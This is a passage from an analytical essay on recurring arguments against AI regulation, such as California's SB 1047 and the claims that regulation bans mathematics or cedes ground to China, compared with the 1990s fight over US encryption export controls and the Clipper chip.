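# Arguments against AI regulation: where they came from, how they spread between jurisdictions, and whether they are true

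## Which arguments recur against AI regulation, and how can they be tested?

Governments began writing laws specifically for artificial intelligence in the early 2020s. The companies, investors, trade groups and politicians who oppose these laws rely on a fairly small set of arguments: that the laws ban mathematics, give China the technological lead, drive companies away, cost too much, protect the largest firms from competition, or leave developers with a patchwork of local rules. Opponents have made these arguments in Sacramento, Washington, Brussels and other capitals, sometimes in almost the same words, and several of the arguments predate the AI debate. Each depends on a factual claim whose truth can vary from law to law.

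### The fight over California's SB 1047

All six arguments circulated in California in 2024, while the state legislature debated Senate Bill 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to cover frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. As Kohler (2024) explained in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training (here 10^26). Developers would have had to take reasonable care against catastrophic harms such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor.

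OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. The company wanted federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws", argued that these would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had written three weeks earlier. a16z (2024) also raised China and departing companies, and added that start-ups would have to pay outside lawyers for work that large companies do in-house, which would favour "big tech". In June, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, had called the bill a "regressive tax" and "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they govern, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. The mathematics argument came from the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen,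 who posted in March that restricting AI "means restricting math, software, and chips" (Fortune, 2024).

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws too, according to a 2026 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and since partly delayed, sorts uses of AI by risk and puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Opponents of state laws have sought a federal law that would override them, which is called preemption. The best-known attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, passed the House of Representatives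 in May 2025 but never became law, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

### Frames and the claims inside them

A frame presents an issue from one viewpoint "to the exclusion of alternate viewpoints", according to a definition that *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest, 2018) adopts from earlier work on the death penalty. In the paper's example, a health care debate about government control over personal choices tends to lead to different policies than a debate about who lacks a doctor. SB 1047 could likewise be framed as a bill about testing dangerous products, about mathematics, or about a race with China. Andreessen has said that his discussions in Washington go differently once somebody brings up China, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023).

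The claim inside a frame is easier to judge true or false than the frame itself, which can be apt or misleading. Nobody on either side disputes the claim inside "AI is mathematics", that training a model is arithmetic and the finished model is a very long list of numbers. The same is true of all software, so the description alone doesn't show whether a duty to test a model before release is wise. To conclude that a law is a mistake, an opponent needs a further claim about what the law would restrict. The table gives that further claim for each of the six arguments.

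| Argument | Typical wording | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Banning mathematics | Restricting AI "means restricting math, software, and chips" (Andreessen, in Fortune) | A law cannot reach dangerous models without also reaching ordinary calculation, research or publication. |
| China will win | Chinese companies "are rapidly catching up" (a16z) | Rules slow domestic developers noticeably, a lead won by going faster lasts, and that lead adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. |
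| Innovation flight | Engineers will leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere" (OpenAI) | Companies move, or withhold products, because of the law, and moving frees them from it. |
| Excessive cost | A "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation" (Midha) | Compliance is expensive next to the cost of building the models in question, and costs more than the harm it prevents. |
| Capture by incumbents | "Blatant regulatory capture" (Midha) | The law weighs more heavily on small rivals than on large firms, even after its thresholds and exemptions. |
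| Patchwork | "A patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI) | Obeying all the state laws costs much more than obeying the strictest one, and a national rule would do the same job. |

Several of these arguments combine more than one claim. The three conditions for the China argument come from Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, who thinks all three fail. He notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safeguards. But a16z cited the same narrowing gap as the reason 2024 was the worst time for new burdens. Abiri and a16z agree on the figure but disagree about how much a small lead is worth.

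In its strong version, the capture argument is that large firms want AI regulation because they would profit from it. In July 2023, Marc Andreessen was calling such firms "bootleggers", after the smugglers who profited from bans on alcohol (Confino 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). This version fits SB 1047 badly, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, as Kohler noted, though Anthropic, which was also within its scope, gave it measured support. The weak version is only that a law can favour large firms, whether or not they asked for it, so those companies' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't refute it.

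Claims about a bill can also go out of date as it is amended. Midha told founders in June 2024 that they would risk jail time, and in August a16z tied that risk to the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. Later amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury, so the warning was wrong about the bill that reached the governor, whether or not it was accurate in June. Lovely's *Lies and deception* accuses the firm of repeatedly telling untruths about SB 1047. Testing that accusation requires comparing each statement with the draft that was current when the firm made it.

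### Hirschman's three types of argument against reform

The economist Albert Hirschman found a similarly small set of arguments in much older disputes. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) covers the opposition to the French Revolution's declaration of rights, to the widening of the vote in the nineteenth century, and to the welfare state in the twentieth. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture drawn from the unfinished book, he starts by arguing that opponents of a reform seldom attack a goal the public approves of. They endorse it, "sincerely or otherwise", and then argue that the means will fail. The letters about SB 1047 follow this pattern closely. a16z called the protection of Californians "a laudable goal, to be sure", and OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions.

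Hirschman sorted the attacks on a reform's means into three theses. The perversity thesis is that the reform produces the opposite of its intended effect. The futility thesis is that it changes nothing that matters. The jeopardy thesis is that it may well work but endangers an earlier achievement that people value.

Capture is the clearest case of perversity among the six AI arguments. In this argument, legislators set out to restrain powerful developers and end up shielding them. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warns, for example, that the bill would further concentrate the industry while "making AI less safe — not more". The China argument is also a perversity argument when the speaker is worried about safety, because the claim is then that rules on careful developers would let careless ones take the lead. Innovation flight is mostly a futility argument, in which developers move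 abroad and take the danger with them. The mathematics argument is a futility argument when it means that no government can stop people from doing mathematics, but a jeopardy argument when the speaker emphasizes free inquiry.

The cost and patchwork arguments belong under jeopardy, though Hirschman reserved that term for cases where a hard-won gain is at risk. He considered the plain weighing of costs against benefits a weaker argument because it compares unlike things. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) meets Hirschman's definition of jeopardy because it describes competition and openness as the basis of California's success in technology "for decades", and the bill as a departure from them.

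Sorting the arguments this way is useful because each type needs different evidence. Perversity is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence that the law's harm outweighs all its good, not just that the law disappoints or has bad side effects. Futility requires evidence that the law has almost no effect. Jeopardy requires measuring both the gain from the new law and the damage to the older achievement.

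Some of these arguments are hard to reconcile. Hirschman observed that one critic can hardly claim that a reform will both backfire badly and have no effect. It is similarly hard to argue both that regulation will drive developers out of a state and that it will help China overtake the United States. If SB 1047 had merely pushed developers from San Francisco to Texas, the United States would have lost little ground to other countries. If the law had still covered them in Texas because they sold to Californians, the argument about China would still hold, but developers would have had no reason to move. a16z's letter combined the two arguments by warning of losses to "other states and countries", including China. But saying that developers would move abroad is a much stronger claim than saying they would move to Austin, and the firm's examples of relocation, including Tesla's headquarters,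 were all moves within the United States.

Labelling an argument this way does not refute it. Hirschman called the perversity thesis "devastating (if true)", and sometimes it is true. The labels also don't identify a political camp. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, a later critique, argues that his three theses describe conservatism in general and miss what is peculiar to reaction. Even "conservative" fits poorly in the AI debate, since the opponents of SB 1047 included Mozilla and the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Hirschman allowed for this in a footnote, saying that any group out of power will use such arguments against whatever the people in power propose.

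In a follow-up essay for The American Prospect, he also analysed his own side, listing three stock arguments of reformers that mirror the others: disaster will follow unless we act now, history is moving our way, and the reform will only strengthen what we already have. Supporters of SB 1047 made the first and third. Anthropic warned of serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years", in a passage that Kohler quotes. Wiener, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), told Lofgren that innovation and public safety are "complementary". If the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is right that a sense of inevitability now works mainly in favour of AI companies, the appeal to history now helps opponents of regulation more than reformers.

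Hirschman thought reformers could most easily drop the warning of disaster and argue from justice instead. That advice suits child support or foreign aid better than AI safety. The case for a law against catastrophic harm is largely a claim about danger, so its supporters cannot drop the warning and have to show that it is sound, just as their opponents have to show that companies will leave.

### How policies spread, and how to tell whether an argument did

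Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the process by which one government's policy choices influence another's. They usually distinguish four mechanisms. Shipan and Volden tested these in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), using smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means that officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. Competition means that they consider how a policy would affect their economy given their neighbours' policies, as when a city fears that a smoking ban will lead smokers to eat in the next town. Imitation means copying a government because of who it is, whatever the results. Pressure, which Shipan and Volden call coercion, means that a stronger government attaches conditions to money or trade, or overrides a weaker one. They found evidence of all four. The effect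 of imitation faded soonest, and large cities learned more readily and worried less about losing business to neighbours.

Competition, learning, imitation and pressure from above all have counterparts in the AI debate. The claim that regulation drives innovation elsewhere is an appeal to competition. A lawmaker who asks what the AI Act did to European start-ups is trying to learn. The signatories of the NetChoice letter accused California of imitation, and quoted an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, on the bill's role in bringing Californian policy into line with Europe's. Preemption is pressure from above, and it has a precedent in the smoking case, where the tobacco industry sought weak state laws that would override strict city ones. Abiri also describes pressure between countries, with the Trump administration pushing allies to deregulate. Opponents of SB 1047 evidently expected laws to spread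 too. Midha warned that passage in California would "set a precedent for other states", and that prospect gives a firm with national interests good reason to fight hard over one state's bill.

Arguments may not spread the way laws do. Gilardi and colleagues studied roughly 52,000 newspaper paragraphs on smoking bans from 49 states. Earlier bans elsewhere in a state's usual network predicted changes in how its newspapers covered practical consequences, such as the effect on bars and casinos, but not in how they covered freedom and health. If AI follows the same pattern, experience abroad should change how people argue about cost and companies leaving, but should leave the mathematics argument mostly unchanged. That is a guess from one policy area, and the effects of smoking bans were easy to observe, for example in a restaurant's takings. The study also links arguments to earlier laws without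 tracing them from one speaker to the next, so a claim that an argument spread needs separate evidence, which comes in three grades.

The best evidence that an argument spread is the same organisation making it in both places. After its campaign in Sacramento, a16z told a national audience that a patchwork of state laws would burden start-ups with compliance costs and weaken the country in "the global AI race". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility in May 2023 of leaving the European Union, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Fifteen months later, the company warned California about departures. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes more generally how officials, activists and business people who work in several states carry lessons from one to another. This evidence shows that the argument moved,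 but not whether it persuaded anybody.

A citation of a foreign example is weaker but still solid evidence, because it shows that the writer knew of the case and found it useful, and it gives the reader something to check. Lofgren's letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, supported its warning about companies leaving by citing Meta's decision to keep its advanced multimodal models out of Europe. The a16z letter cited Meta too, and added Apple. The headline of the news report it cited for Apple described only a possible delay, and the report attributed it to the EU's "big tech law", which is a competition statute, not the AI Act. Foreign examples can serve opposite purposes. The NetChoice letter used Europe as a warning, whereas OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for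 AI.

Similar wording is the weakest grade of evidence that an argument was borrowed, because people facing similar laws often raise similar objections independently. OpenAI's 2025 letter and a16z's federal post both mention about 1,000 state AI bills in one year. One may have taken the figure from the other, or both may have used the same public tally. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". His remark resembles much of what Californians had heard in the summer of 2024, but it also resembles what opponents of regulation have said about many other industries.

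### Why an interested speaker can still be right

Most of the people quoted so far have money or standing at stake. In its letter, a16z said its holdings in nearly 100 AI companies gave it "keen insight" into the technology. An investor with that many holdings has a strong reason to dislike regulation, and also knows more than most legislators about what a start-up spends on lawyers.

Motives are also too easy to find. Anthropic's support for a bill that would have bound it could be read as testimony against its own interest, or as the behavior of one of Andreessen's "bootleggers", who back regulation because they stand to profit from it. The AI Now Institute draws attention to Sam Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and whose company, OpenAI, was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later. The two positions may be consistent, since OpenAI's letter asked for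 federal rules and a person can want national regulation but oppose a state's version of it. Every party to the dispute can be suspected in this way, so suspicion cannot show which of them is right.

A speaker's interest does affect how much weight to give their unsupported claims. If a16z would have opposed SB 1047 whatever the draft contained, a legislator can learn very little about the bill from its opposition. But anyone can look up the figures, statutes and news reports in its letter. Hirschman advised reformers to read their opponents because opponents have a "particularly sharp eye" for the real dangers in a proposal. Mozilla has spent 25 years fighting large technology companies and has little in common with a venture capital firm, yet it also expected SB 1047 to concentrate the industry. Agreement between speakers with such different interests makes the capture argument more worth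 testing, though both were making predictions about a law that never took effect.

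## How did similar arguments fare against encryption controls in the 1990s?

The 1990s dispute over encryption offers a better test of arguments against AI regulation than SB 1047 does. Newsom vetoed that bill, so nobody can check what it would have done to start-ups or to California. In the 1990s the United States government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Software companies and civil liberties groups fought the restrictions, arguing that they censored mathematics, could not work, and gave business to foreign competitors. Opponents of AI regulation make similar arguments. By January 2000 the government had given up most of the encryption controls.

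### What the government controlled

The strength of an encryption product depends largely on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all takes 65,536 times (2^16) as long for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit key. The common American standard, the 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 history, *Encryption Technology*, an attack in January 1997 broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, and a later attack broke a 56-bit key in less than a day.

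Americans could use and import encryption of any strength, but exporting it required permission. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress, describes two lists. The State Department's munitions list treated most products for keeping messages secret as military equipment. The Commerce Department's list, for goods with both civilian and military uses, was more lenient. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used 40-bit keys.

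The choice of list made a large practical difference. Commerce officials had to decide within 120 days and consider whether equivalent products were sold abroad, and a court could review their refusals. The State Department had no deadline, could disregard foreign products, and was not subject to court review. The rules also affected American customers, because companies often avoided the cost of building separate domestic and foreign versions by selling only the weaker one.

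After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies built. Officials did not expect to hold encryption back forever, so evidence that it would eventually spread did not show that the policy had failed.

### From the Clipper chip to the rules of January 2000

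In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a telephone chip called Clipper, which would give people strong encryption but let police decrypt their calls with a court order. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, chose the encryption method. The chip relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys for officials to use. The Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would each hold half of every key, and investigators would need both halves. Buying the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

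Few people outside government wanted Clipper. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while getting around the feature that gave the police access. The administration then proposed that private parties hold the keys instead of government agencies, and began calling the scheme "key recovery".

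The National Research Council committee recommended a middle course in May 1996. It wanted no law against making, selling or using any form of encryption inside the United States. It thought the government should experiment with key escrow, which was still unproven, but not promote it aggressively. It said export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and approved foreign companies should get stronger ones quickly if they agreed to provide decrypted data on lawful request. The thirteen of its sixteen members who had security clearances concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without seeing classified material.

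In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The licences ran for six months at a time and depended on progress. The next month President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. In September 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, asked Congress to require key recovery in products sold within the United States too, but the White House didn't adopt the idea.

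A year later the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that it would end limits on key length, and the Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. Companies could now export retail encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to non-government buyers everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. This went well beyond what the committee had recommended in 1996. Congress had little direct part in the change. In the House, 257 members co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, but no encryption bill from either side became law.

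### Code is speech

Opponents of the controls took their version of the mathematics argument to court, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a kind of expression. Requiring a licence to publish it would then be a "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it occurs, which the First Amendment rarely permits. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold, 1999), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the controls as a restraint on "professors of mathematics" who wanted to share ideas with foreign students and colleagues.

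Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, a type of algorithm the government allowed people to export, into an encryption tool. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech, and in December she held that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in August 1997. An appeals court upheld her ruling in May 1999, and the government asked it to reconsider.

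The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included printed source code, but not a disk with the same code on it. Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case in March 1996, calling the export of the disk a "political question" that was not for the courts. Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he wanted to teach foreign students with an encryption program he had written. Judge James Gwin ruled against him in July 1998. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000, but by then the government had relaxed the rules.

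Karn's case best illustrates the argument's appeal, since it is hard to see what restricting a disk achieves when anybody can post the book abroad and type in the code. The best reply is that a disk is a tool as well as a text, and a government may have good reason to regulate the tool. Kehl and colleagues quote a 1994 interview with John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sponsored Bernstein's suit. He described a continuum from a book about cryptography, through source code and compiled programs, to a machine that only encrypts, and acknowledged that it was unclear where on it the right to export ended. Courts have yet to settle where an AI model's weights would fall on this continuum.

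### The genie is out of the bottle

Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in 1991, and people soon copied it around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The government had trouble following its own export rules. Walker (1994), the president of the security firm Trusted Information Systems, told a Senate subcommittee that NIST had put a document containing DES source code on the internet without an export warning. Computers in Denmark, Britain and Taiwan copied it immediately. In 1998 the American company that had bought PGP announced that a Swiss firm had written its own version from a published book, which was legal to export.

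All this is good evidence that the controls could not contain knowledge, but weaker evidence that they had no effect on what people used. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, draws on 2021 interviews in which several participants in the dispute recalled PGP as too difficult for ordinary users. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency would gladly have let small developers write encryption if large companies had stayed out of it, because it expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit. The National Research Council found in 1996 that controls could slow the spread of encryption products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge", and that they had already had a "nontrivial impact" worldwide.

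In Hirschman's terms this was a futility argument, and its strong form, that the controls did nothing, was wrong. Their effects outlasted them by fifteen years. In 2015 researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an eavesdropper could force a secure web connection to fall back on the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which engineers had never fully removed. The attacks do support the separate complaint that the controls made law-abiding people less safe.

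Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, combined the two points more carefully in testimony to Congress. He argued that criminals and hostile governments could already get strong encryption, while ordinary people still lacked it in the mass-market products they used. Defenders of the controls replied that criminals have to deal with banks and airlines, whose systems the police might still be able to read, and that criminals had kept using telephones despite decades of wiretaps.

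### Foreign availability

Opponents also argued that foreigners could buy equivalent products from companies outside the United States. If so, the controls cost American firms sales without keeping encryption from anybody. According to Walker, the administration had answered that no foreign products were commercially available. The Software Publishers Association commissioned a survey in 1993 to check, and it found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

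That result disproved the administration's claim, but the foreign lead did not last. By May 1994 Walker had counted 340 foreign products and 423 American ones, and in 1997 his firm counted 656 and 963. He also bought DES programs from several countries and had some examined. Those programs encrypted data correctly but used shortcuts, such as deriving keys from words the user typed, as did American commercial products. Walker's company developed security products, so he had an interest in the answer, but he gave the senators a list of the confirmed products and brought several to the hearing.

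Product counts give an obscure program the same weight as a bestseller and mix strong products with weak ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, and confirmed strong encryption in at least 167 of them. By then defenders of the controls admitted that strong foreign products existed, but said few people used them. The surveys could not settle that, because they did not measure use.

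Another version of the argument was about skill rather than sales. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe (1998) pointed to strong algorithms from other countries and wrote that American cryptographers had "no monopoly on the mathematical knowledge" behind them. This was true, and it made a permanent American advantage in encryption unlikely under any export rules.

### Lost markets

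Some lost sales are easy to document. Semaphore Communications, a small American company, told Walker it had hoped to bid on securing the computer network of Hong Kong's immigration department. It asked for a ruling first and was refused in April 1993. The competing bidders all offered equipment from Racal, a British firm that faced no such restriction. The Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged in a 1996 study that some companies' exports could grow "by orders of magnitude" if they could sell stronger encryption. But Walker thought nobody could estimate the total accurately, since many foreign customers had stopped asking American companies for products they couldn't supply.

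The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, forecast in its report *Finding the Key* (1998) that encryption controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The estimate included lost sales of encryption, slower growth in industries that depended on it, savings that businesses would miss, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy.

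*Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000), a study by an economist at the Congressional Research Service, estimated the yearly cost of all American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. These controls covered high-performance computers, telecommunications equipment and precision machine tools as well as encryption.

| Estimate | What it measures | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Strategy Institute | All losses from encryption controls | $7–19 billion, averaged over five years |
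| 1995 study used by Elwell | Lost export sales from all the controls | $10–40 billion, most likely $21–27 billion |
| Elwell | Lost national income from all the controls | $0.5–14 billion, most likely $2–4 billion |

The ranges overlap. But even the Institute's lowest figure for encryption alone is well above what Elwell thought most likely for everything together.

Part of the gap arises because lost sales overstate the cost to the economy. Suppose a company loses a $100 million foreign contract. Its programmers write something else instead, which is probably worth somewhat less. Some products that would have gone abroad are sold more cheaply at home, so domestic buyers gain part of what the seller loses. The country also imports less, which hurts consumers but helps domestic firms that compete with imports. After adding up these effects in studies of other trade policies, Elwell put the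 national cost at 5% to 35% of the lost sales, so the $100 million contract would cost the country between $5 million and $35 million. He got his outer limits by taking 5% of $10 billion and 35% of $40 billion. Lost sales are still a fair measure of the harm to the company itself, which may be severe.

Applying Elwell's percentages to the Institute's forecast would be a mistake, though, because the forecast covered more than sales. Savings that customers never make are an economic cost. So is slower growth, if it happens, and over many years it could outweigh everything else. Economists who expect losses from slower growth think they fall hardest on firms at the technological frontier, which need large foreign markets to pay for research. Elwell considered these losses much less certain than the immediate ones, noting that American income per head had grown by a steady 1.8% a year for 125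 years under very different trade policies. His own estimate may be too low for encryption, because it relied on sales figures from 1995, when online commerce had barely begun.

Other figures also suggest that the Institute's forecast was high. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, written to oppose the controls, cited the Institute's estimate of $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion for 1999 alone, but put the whole domestic market for encryption products at just over $1 billion. Most of the predicted loss therefore probably lay in knock-on effects, which are the hardest part to estimate. The Institute also estimated that key escrow would raise the upper total from $96 billion to $140 billion, or by about $9 billion a year, but the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost of mandatory escrow to consumers at $200 million to $2 billion a year. The journalist Jonathan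 Gregg reported both figures on the day the study came out, in a news item that his colleague Declan McCullagh circulated as *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (1998). Gregg asked whether the study just represented "someone's best guesses".

The forecast was never tested, because the government lifted most of the controls less than two years into the five-year period. Kehl and colleagues credit the change with helping to start the internet economy, and name eBay, PayPal and Amazon among the companies that depended on secure transactions. But all three began while the export limits were still in force. They could use strong encryption with American customers, and the rules made exceptions for financial transactions, so their success is little evidence of what the controls cost. The claim that American firms were losing business was well supported, but the estimate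 of tens of billions of dollars in losses was not.

### Which argument persuaded the government?

Jarvis and Martin tried to establish why the administration abandoned key escrow. They approached 55 people involved, and just over 20% agreed to an interview. The eleven people they list include officials, lobbyists, cryptographers and privacy advocates. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the decisive factor was most likely industry's argument that escrow would shut American companies out of foreign markets. They gave much less weight to PGP, the court cases and the deadlock in Congress.

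The most important witness was Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and said the policy papers sent to senior officials had never treated the free speech cases as material. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly defended Clipper, also said industry had played perhaps the largest role. William Reinsch, who ran export policy at the Commerce Department, called industry's resistance important but didn't think any single factor explained the outcome.

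Foreign governments made industry's argument more believable. American firms could hardly sell products abroad with built-in access for American police unless other countries accepted the arrangement, and in October 1997 the European Commission opposed it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was more ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service points out that its guidelines said national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys, which neither endorsed the idea nor ruled it out. Kehl and colleagues nonetheless say that the OECD rejected escrow.

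Baker agreed that the market argument had been effective, but he told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He suggested that companies might have made escrow acceptable abroad by, for example, keeping the keys for products sold in Turkey under the control of Turkish courts, in Turkey. But no company wanted to try, and nobody would have trusted the NSA's opinion of a software market. Baker had worked for the losing side, so he had a motive to think that the winning argument was bad. Jim Dempsey, who had worked for the winning side at the Center for Democracy and Technology, would not vouch for the argument either, and said that it became "an almost immovable object" whether or not it was true.

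The study provides only limited evidence. Its subjects were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and most of the people approached did not take part. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may have withheld classified information and that everyone involved had a reputation to protect. Some interviewees had lobbied for industry, which gave them a reason to believe that lobbying worked.

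The eleven also disagreed among themselves. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, didn't see industry as a big influence and credited the court rulings and the public outcry over privacy. The study reasonably questions whether he was well placed to judge, but he is one of only a few people in the sample who worked inside the government. Baker himself thought the technology companies won because they had the privacy groups on their side. The study explains the end of key escrow, which it dates to late 1997, better than the end of the export limits. The administration kept its key recovery condition on 56-bit exports until September 1998, and limits on stronger products lasted until 2000.

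### The harm to intelligence collection

The government's main warning was that strong encryption would prevent its intelligence agencies and the police from reading communications. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, later described the damage to intelligence collection as "minimal". Few people used encryption at first, because it was expensive and awkward and slowed computers down. The growth of the internet also gave the agencies so much new material that the period became a "golden age" for them. The article gives no figures, and outsiders have no way to measure what the agencies failed to collect.

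The agencies had also found other ways to read encrypted data. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme called BULLRUN, under which the NSA worked to break internet encryption and to insert weaknesses into commercial products. According to a British intelligence document from 2010, the effort had begun about a decade earlier, around the time the export controls ended. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in secret methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, the small loss of intelligence after 2000 does not show that the agencies could manage without access to encrypted data. They may have continued to get it covertly, in ways that made everyone who used the weakened products less secure.

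Baker maintains that the NSA's warning was right but early. In 2021 he said the consequences of unbreakable encryption in mass-market products were only beginning to appear. The Cipher Brief's explanation is compatible with his view, since it depends on encryption being inconvenient and rare. Those conditions had begun to change by September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default.

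## Does regulating AI amount to banning mathematics?

The best-known source of the mathematics argument in the AI debate is Marc Andreessen. He published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). In the essay, he called the fear of an AI catastrophe "a conspiracy theory about math and code", criticizing the people he called "Baptists", who sincerely believe in restrictions. In a post from the same year, he also used the mathematics argument against regulation, describing regulation of "AI (math)" as "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". His line about restricting "math, software, and chips" followed in March 2024.

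That July, Andreessen said the government was prepared to go that far. He and Ben Horowitz, his firm's other founder, recorded a podcast endorsing Donald Trump. According to Fortune, they said on it that they had warned the Biden administration that regulating AI by technology, rather than by application, might end in a ban on some kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said the administration replied, verbatim, that "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

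This account is Andreessen's own. Fortune's report does not name any official, and Sam Altman has disputed Andreessen's description of such meetings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but it did not classify any mathematics. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because universities went on teaching nuclear physics after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret. If an official did make the remark, it was alarming, but it described a power the administration thought it had rather than a rule anyone had drafted.

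Opponents of encryption controls made the same argument in the 1990s. Andreessen was close to that dispute because he co-founded Netscape, which had to sell a version of its browser with weaker encryption abroad. He could plausibly have taken the argument from there, though this connection doesn't prove that he did.

### Rules on research and rules on uses

The best version of the argument, which Andreessen and Horowitz say they put to the White House, is that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, comparing the result with real text and adjusting the numbers slightly. Weather forecasting and medical imaging rely on much the same arithmetic. A law against using AI for fraud affects only people who commit fraud, while a law on how people build models affects everyone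 who builds them, including the many who will never harm anybody. A researcher working on a general method cannot foresee everything that others will do with it. Nobody can recall a method once it is published, so a rule introduced after that will mainly restrain the people who obey it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered a simpler version of this argument at a San Francisco conference in November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, according to *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024). He said that by the same reasoning, nobody should have feared Hitler, since "the whole universe is math". His reply refutes the idea that something made of mathematics can't be dangerous, but it doesn't address the point about research and uses, because someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still want the law to apply only after a harmful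 act.

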